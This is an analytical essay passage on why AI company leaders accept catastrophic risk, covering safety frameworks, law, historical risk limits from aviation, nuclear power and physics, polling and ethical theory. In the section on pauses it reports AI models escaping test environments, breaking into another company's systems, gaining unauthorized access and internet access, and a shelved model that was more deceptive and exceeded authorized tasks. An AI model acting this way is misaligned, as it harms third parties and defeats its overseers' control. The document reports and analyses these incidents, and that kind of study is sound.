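Musk made the best-known remark about personal motive on July 9, 2025, while presenting xAI's Grok 4 model. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be. Even then, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

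Someone who values seeing superintelligence arrive gains something even if it ends in disaster. If that experience is worth v, going ahead pays when (1 − p)g − pl + v > 0, so

p* = (g + v)/(g + l).

For the project that gains 10 or loses 90, a v of 5 raises p* from 10% to 15%. Curiosity can therefore make a person accept more risk, but only if holding back would mean missing the event. If rivals will build superintelligence regardless, the person will see it either way, and v doesn't affect the decision. Musk had said a month earlier that AI was happening with or without him, so his remark sounds more like a consolation than a reason. It was also an unscripted line at a product launch, which makes it weak evidence.

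In a 2025 interview, Amodei linked his father's death both to his urgency to build beneficial AI and to his warnings, according to Fortune (2025). He was angry at being called a "doomer", and said the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely was an "outrageous lie". A wish for faster cures could make delay harder to accept, even for someone in good health.

Larry Page, Google's co-founder, may have a different reason for accepting the risk. According to several people Obsolete cites, Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and sees superintelligence as the next step in evolution. If these second-hand reports are right, he would consider the replacement of humans by machines a smaller loss than most people do, so he could accept the risk without being greedy or mistaken about the odds.

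### Bosses with other businesses to run

Most heads of large, diversified technology companies play down the danger from AI. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said "more hysterical". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea overhyped in 2018. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. That year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train AI, told a *New Yorker* writer that AI worked no differently from a microwave.

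Obsolete uses these remarks, which date from 2024 or earlier, to argue that talk of extinction can't be an industry sales pitch, because if it were, the biggest companies would join in. It describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, partly for fear of how lawmakers would see Facebook.

Several explanations fit this contrast. A company with huge existing businesses has a lot to lose from new rules, so its chief has a motive to see the danger as silly. But people also choose work that fits what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could transform or destroy the world is more likely to found an AI company than someone who expects only better software. The founders' fear and the other bosses' calm could therefore both predate any financial stake. The contrast also has exceptions, such as Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott,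 who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### What they own and control

OpenAI raised $122 billion in spring 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). By September it was hoping to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and Anthropic at close to $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

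Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which is unusual for the leader of an AI company. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave him none either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that he had a large portfolio of other investments, including in companies that do business with OpenAI, so he can still profit from OpenAI's success.

Amodei and his co-founders hold shares in Anthropic. At a $2 trillion valuation, each 1% of the company would be worth $20 billion. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed, also warned of damage on the scale of civilization. A founder with a 1% stake who kept the pledge would still have $4 billion.

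Musk was already the world's richest person, so more money would be a poor reason for him to risk dying. Power and a place in history are harder to get in other ways, and they don't appear in securities filings.

AI company leaders differ in how much formal control they have over their companies. Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. A trust meant to represent the public can appoint and remove most of Anthropic's directors, according to Huxiu. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. An earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, so a legal right to remove a leader may not be enough when staff and investors want him to stay.

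Both men say that this much power makes them uneasy. Amodei told CBS in 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). In August 2026, Altman said he worried that a handful of people or companies would end up in control of AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Making such remarks requires little sacrifice, and neither man has given up his post.

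**Longer lives.** *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a start-up that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. OpenAI has since trained a model to help with Retro's research. Amodei suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could double the human lifespan. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs.

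These interests don't show that anyone is reckless. Retro's success could even make Altman more patient, because he would have less to gain from hurrying superintelligence. Leaders who fear AI also share an interest in longevity with some who don't. Bezos, who thinks the fear is overhyped, has reportedly invested in Altos Labs, another company that works on ageing.

Leaders also have private reasons to be careful. Altman and Musk have young children. A company that caused a deadly accident would lose customers, and its chief would be remembered for it. The law adds some pressure. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for $150 billion and lost before a jury in May 2026, Fortune reported, though that suit concerned OpenAI's history rather than its safety.

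### A resignation two months early

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on the main stage of training AI models and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026 (September 7, according to Nolan), he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

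Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He complained that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call either company's safety work fake.

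The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

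Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, in which he still owned shares. Those shares might have gained value if his warning had hurt only Anthropic.

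He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Colleagues sometimes struck him as excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on.

This episode best supports two explanations for why Anthropic keeps building: competitive pressure and a sincere belief that taking part reduces the risk. Coxon, who was leaving, and Marks, who was staying, both described them. Ignorance of the danger fits the episode poorly. Motivated reasoning remains possible, since an exaggerated fear of a rival would help a company feel comfortable racing. All the witnesses were employees, who may know what their leaders say in meetings but can't know what each leader would do with nothing to gain.

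Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centers and partly to a cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of the post's audience is not extra evidence that its claims are true.

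### The charge that warnings are marketing

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a planned sale of shares. In June the computer scientist Cal Newport had already called such warnings "doom trolling" in Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) had argued that Amodei wanted the kind of rules that Anthropic could afford.

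A warning about AI can help the company that issues it because it signals to investors that the product is powerful. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI* describes how Altman said in early September 2026 that the next models would be "sobering for everybody", then promised entrepreneurs "genius-level employees" four days later. Both statements advertise how capable the models are. Warnings may also attract worried researchers to the company or lead to rules that burden smaller rivals.

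Until 2024, though, leaders warned less about AI's dangers as they had more to sell, which suggests that fear was not mainly a sales tool. Altman stopped talking about the dangers, and Amodei wrote at length about how well things could go, partly to change his reputation for being gloomy. The louder warnings of 2026 are harder to interpret, because they came both as the companies prepared to sell shares and after AI systems had broken out of their test environments.

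In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. Their opposition also counts against the theory that companies warn about AI because they want regulation, since companies with that motive should have welcomed the bill. Companies that meant their warnings arguably should have welcomed it too, though opposition to a single bill is weak evidence.

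Using fear to advertise AI is also risky. After Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the danger "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing to ban superintelligence. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei had spent part of August denying that he was to blame for the public's sense of doom. But warnings are legally useful, because a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Nolan notes that both companies must describe their risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before selling shares.

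A person can sincerely believe a warning and also notice that it is good for business. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). About a week later Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

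On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks. Ten days later, according to Nolan, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. From September 20 to October 1 it again halted training, along with evaluation, of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and, at several stages of development, requires a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough.

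Pausing after an accident is weak evidence about a leader's motives, because a purely selfish leader would also pause if the company's software had just broken into another firm and a share sale was approaching.

OpenAI paused twice within two months and remained at the front, although leaders often say that no company can stop alone. This shows that the race leaves some room for choice. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, so a company might still fall behind if it paused for a year. Altman has also hinted at a joint safety plan with rivals (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Such a plan would be a sensible response for someone who wants to slow down and fears losing ground.

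OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that *The Wall Street Journal* had found the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

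This is better evidence of sincerity than a pause, because OpenAI had no public accident with this model to respond to. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so commercial self-interest could have led to the same decision. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, saying that safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment". In 2023 he had already said that one reason to stay private was that he might one day have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). This consistency counts in his favour, but Nolan had reported days before his announcement that the sale was already slipping towards 2027. Altman also says he would have no problem defying investors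 to halt development (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*), though he hasn't yet had to do so for longer than two weeks.

### Three dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said its investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts.

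If the researchers are right, the dismissals suggest self-interest, or an organization protecting itself from bad news. If OpenAI is right, they were ordinary discipline at a company with secrets that rivals and spies want. Both accounts could be partly true, because a manager may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against a critic. It would help to know whether OpenAI has also dismissed people who leaked information for other reasons, and what its agreement with METR allowed.

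The effect on the remaining staff is the same whichever account is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees conclude that talking to an evaluator can get them fired, less bad news will reach the people in charge, even if nobody intended that. A leader could then sincerely underestimate the danger because colleagues had stopped mentioning it.

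### Anthropic's record and METR's review

Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that can carry out a complete cyberattack on its own and had found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Defenders weren't ready for it, and the delay cost Anthropic revenue, according to Huxiu's summary of the June interview. Much of the harm from an early release would have fallen on strangers, so the decision is hard to explain as protecting customers from a bad product. That makes it better evidence of concern for others than OpenAI's shelved model. But Anthropic would also have suffered if hackers had used Mythos in a wave of attacks.

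Other evidence points to competitive pressure. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment in its safety policy to act even if rivals didn't. In September, Amodei told CBS News "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*), while asking for industry-wide limits. A leader who wants to slow down but doesn't trust competitors to follow would behave this way, but so could one who wants to look responsible without losing ground.

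Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR gave a rare outside assessment of that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 20, 2026). Its best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

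Anthropic reached a convenient conclusion by methods that might have missed evidence for the opposite one, as we would expect if its reasoning was motivated. But the science is immature, and a neutral company might have produced a report with the same gaps. Anthropic also let METR, a critical evaluator, see material it had withheld from the public, and METR published an unflattering verdict. This is some evidence that Anthropic cared about more than appearances.

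The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured. METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low will also weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay as good as they were in July.

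## Who sets the acceptable level of AI risk today, and what the public wants

When Anthropic described the risk from its models as low, METR could question the evidence, but Anthropic alone had decided what level of risk was acceptable. Other frontier AI companies also decide this for themselves. Each writes a safety framework, a policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks, and then judges for itself whether it has complied. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. Twelve have done so, but six that made the promise had not by late 2025.

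### What the companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve AI companies' safety frameworks with normal practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

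The companies scored especially badly on stating the most risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Some companies did specify a level of harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But none of the twelve said what probability of such harm it would accept. Nearly all scored zero on asking outsiders or the public what the limit should be.

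Most of the limits in the frameworks are capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. One of OpenAI's concerns AI that speeds up AI research fivefold for several months. Calculating the risk from a capability requires several more estimates. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, there is a 10% chance each year that someone seriously tries, safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and 5% of the remaining attempts succeed. The yearly risk is then 10% × 10% × 5%, or one in 2,000. A company can publish the capability threshold and the safeguards without saying that it considers this risk acceptable.

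Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model, reasoning that their own models would then add little risk. But every company can reason this way. If five companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each can correctly say that the other four create most of the danger, yet the total is still about 5%.

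These scores measure documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The benchmark was deliberately demanding. The researchers' organization, SaferAI, had also helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment, so its score applies to the older version.

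### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". These companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. A signatory must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, include a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is too high. Each company proposes its own criteria, but regulators can challenge them.

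California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The fine is also small for the companies with the strictest duties, which all have annual revenue above $500 million.

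New York came closer to setting a real limit on risk. Its legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and that version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The revised version drops the ban, requires companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and takes effect in January 2027.

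All three sets of rules address how large a harm must be before it matters, but none sets the maximum probability of such a harm that a company may accept.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, and developers must show that their products meet the standard, according to CFG, a think tank in Brussels.

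According to European guidance on the rule, regulators based aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours on a rough estimate. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. A tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which made about one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic faults, and divided by 100 to get a limit for each.

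In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, an added risk of about one in two million a year. The commission also aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core, which would not necessarily kill anyone, below one in 10,000 a year.

Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, or about 1% a year. That is some 20,000 times the risk limit for people living near a nuclear reactor, and this ignores that a reactor accident would leave most of humanity alive.

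A defender of AI companies could argue that these limits are meant for mature technologies. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a superintelligence turns against people. This makes it hard to check whether a company has met a limit, but it isn't a reason to assume the risk is low. A defender could also argue that AI's benefits might be far greater than those of another power station. That is a reason for a different limit, which someone would still have to choose and defend.

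Numerical targets don't guarantee safety either. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged the cores of five power reactors, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American target. But having a target lets people see that the record fell short of it.

### Risks that people choose

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks society accepts from those people already tolerate. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity with estimates of their benefits in dollars. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them than when someone else imposes them. Applied crudely to AI, this ratio would mean that people who would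 freely run a 10% risk might tolerate only a 0.01% risk imposed by a company.

Starr also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable. By contrast, under the formula for the highest risk worth taking, p* = g/(g + l), doubling a small gain only roughly doubles p*. A leader who promises enormous benefits could use Starr's rule to justify taking much larger risks. However, Starr based the rule on a handful of familiar activities, none of which could end the world or cure ageing.

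Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on how one handled the numbers. A deeper objection is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly. Their 76 participants, members of a civic group in Oregon and their spouses, rated 30 activities and technologies and thought many of them should be safer. They wanted stricter standards for involuntary risks, as Starr had found, and also for risks that were unfamiliar, poorly understood or outside their control.

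The factor of 1,000 is therefore unreliable, and lack of choice is only part of what makes a risk unwelcome. These caveats matter little for AI, because an AI catastrophe would have nearly all the features that made people demand more safety.

### When physicists judged their own experiments

Like AI developers today, the scientists who built the atomic bomb decided on everyone's behalf whether their work might destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, later recalled that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. But Hans Bethe, who checked Teller's idea, insisted that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible,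 so Compton may have misremembered the figure.

The project's fullest written analysis, by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first test. It found that the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as the reaction produced it, even at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could reach. The report still called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The physicists were right, but they worked in secret, in a race against Germany, and nobody outside the project could check the calculations or object to the limit.

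A public dispute followed in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a new particle collider. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used this evidence to calculate that the chance of disaster was below one in 50 million.

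The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a risk of one in 50 million was far too high. With six billion people then alive, it amounted to 120 deaths on average. The most cautious bound from a second team, one in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 members of the public. Kent compared the figures with official policy on radiation and concluded that the risk should be no higher than about one in a million billion a year, even without counting the lives of future generations. Including them would lower the limit further.

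Kent's criticism was more about the limit than the physics. The second team also had theoretical reasons, possibly good ones, to rule out a disaster altogether. But physicists who were keen to see the results had treated a "very small" risk as "small enough", which doesn't follow when everyone's life is at stake.

It is doubtful that any calculation could show a risk to be as small as Kent required. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the argument itself may contain a mistake. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is wrong, and the risk would be one in a million if it were, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in a billion. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, made such a mistake. They wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't take part in the reaction, and the explosion was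 about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

AI companies compare poorly with the Brookhaven physicists, who argued over whether a risk of one in 50 million was too high, even though most of them thought the true risk was zero. Several AI leaders put the risk from their own field above one in ten. Unlike the physicists, they have the excuse that rivals may build the technology anyway.

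### What experts and the public say they want

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements, and also held a public consultation. Participants generally wanted several groups to set thresholds together, and opposed leaving the job solely to companies or solely to governments. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They also warned that companies might, intentionally or not, underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

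There was no agreement on how to justify a particular number. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them seem more popular than they are.

AI researchers and the public disagree more about AI's benefits than about its harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers around the world and compared their answers with the British public's answers to similar questions. Both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. But 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't improve people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

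The researchers estimate a larger g in the formula, so they should accept a higher risk even if they agree with everyone else about the danger. Their estimate may be higher because they know more about what AI can do or because they are fond of their own field, but the survey doesn't show which. The researchers answered in 2024 and the public in 2023, so the gap may have changed since.

Americans mostly want AI to slow down. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another poll from that month, in which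 half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

Support for a ban varies between polls. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that 68 percent of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that in October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. These results could all be true if people want to delay superintelligence but continue developing ordinary AI, though some respondents may have agreed with whatever pollsters proposed.

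### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

Polls about speed don't reveal anyone's p*. To measure it, researchers have to ask people whether they would accept a stated risk in return for a stated benefit. No well-known survey has done this for human extinction, but *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey that comes close. It asked 933 Australians about catastrophic risk from AI, and half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

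That is far below the 33% risk that someone with 40 years left to live should accept for 20 extra years if they cared only about living longer. A person who refuses a 1% risk treats the catastrophe as at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. The result partly supports Olle Häggström's guess that most people would refuse a 1% risk for a vastly longer life, although here half of people refused and the benefit was smaller.

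Eighty percent of the Australians would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. At the world's present death rate, about 7% of people would die during a ten-year delay, which is more than the 4.5 percentage points of risk it would remove. A population that expected AI to let its members live for centuries, and cared only about that, should therefore oppose the delay. The respondents may not have expected such long lives, or may have cared about people who will outlive them. Most middle-aged people would die before a 50-year delay ended, so its supporters are very unlikely to have been thinking only of themselves.

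This is the best available evidence that the public would tolerate far less risk than some AI leaders say they are taking. But it comes from a single survey in one country, and Noetel, who helped run it, argues for stronger regulation. Respondents were also choosing between imaginary futures, so their choices had no consequences for them. People who say they would wait ten years might feel differently if a parent had a disease that AI seemed about to cure.

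Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Ninety-four percent of the Australians wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. If the half who didn't refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe would accept it, at least 44% of the sample held both views. It is easy to agree that AI should be as safe as flying when the question doesn't mention any trade-offs.

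### How far the question changes the answer

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on public opinion and warned that results depend heavily on how researchers phrase a question, whom they ask and when. Answers to questions about danger, for example, differ widely. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, two-thirds of American adults thought AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 voters polled that year called extinction likely. Only 6% of the same voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many people who say extinction is likely may not believe it firmly enough to act on it, or may think that voting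 won't help.

Researchers' answers can look equally inconsistent. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median 5% or 10% chance of something like human extinction, depending on which of four versions of the question they were asked, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Yet only 3% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their biggest worry. Both results can be true, because someone can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about current misuse of AI. But a campaigner could give very different impressions of what experts think by quoting only one result or only the other.

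Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. In 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a statement that the heads of the three best-known AI companies had signed. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. Kestin and Soares (2026) cite both figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In their own survey of people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about his book on extinction from AI, 93% agreed before the talk began.

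An hour later, the audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or a similar disaster had risen from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The sample was small and self-selected, and its members had just heard a persuasive speaker. But if one evening can change newcomers' estimates that much, a single poll is a weak basis for a permanent limit on risk, and whoever explains the question to the public will have much influence over the answer.

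## Who should decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable

Many people say they would accept far less risk than AI companies are taking. Whether the public's view should be decisive depends on what makes it permissible to put other people in danger. If only the total benefit counts, a leader could be right to overrule a public that misjudges its own interests. But if people are entitled to a say over dangers to their own lives, a leader who overrules them can wrong them even when the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

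### Adding up benefits and answering to each person

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the drawbridge starts to rise. The driver asks a passenger travelling with two relatives whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to release OpenAI's GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but billions of lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked permission.

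GPT-5's release didn't cause a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle whether releasing it was right. A driver who jumps a car over a gap without asking the passengers has treated them badly, even if the car lands safely.

Judging risk by expected deaths sets a very strict limit. Even a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept for AI's benefits their "Faust parameter". Aaronson puts his own at 2% because AI might save humanity from other dangers.

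Häggström warns against applying such a number to one release at a time, because the risks add up. For 20 releases to carry a total risk of no more than 2%, each could carry only about 0.1%.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses can also obscure who loses. For example, a technology might give everyone 20 more years if it works and kill everyone if it fails. Suppose three older people have 10 years left to live and a child has 60. At a 40% risk of failure, each older person gains 8 years on average (60% of 20, minus 40% of 10), while the child loses 12. Together they gain 12 years, so judging by the total would mean going ahead.

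The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects sums like this in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that they should compare objections one person at a time instead of adding them up. His best-known example is a technician trapped by fallen electrical equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him no matter how many millions are watching, because no single viewer's loss is comparable to his.

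By the same reasoning, the child's expected loss of 12 years outweighs any one adult's expected gain of 8, so the launch would be wrong. But if the risk of extinction is 20%, the child gains 4 years on average and each adult gains 14. Nobody then has an objection based on their own lifespan, so requiring that the launch be justified to each person can still permit a large risk of extinction.

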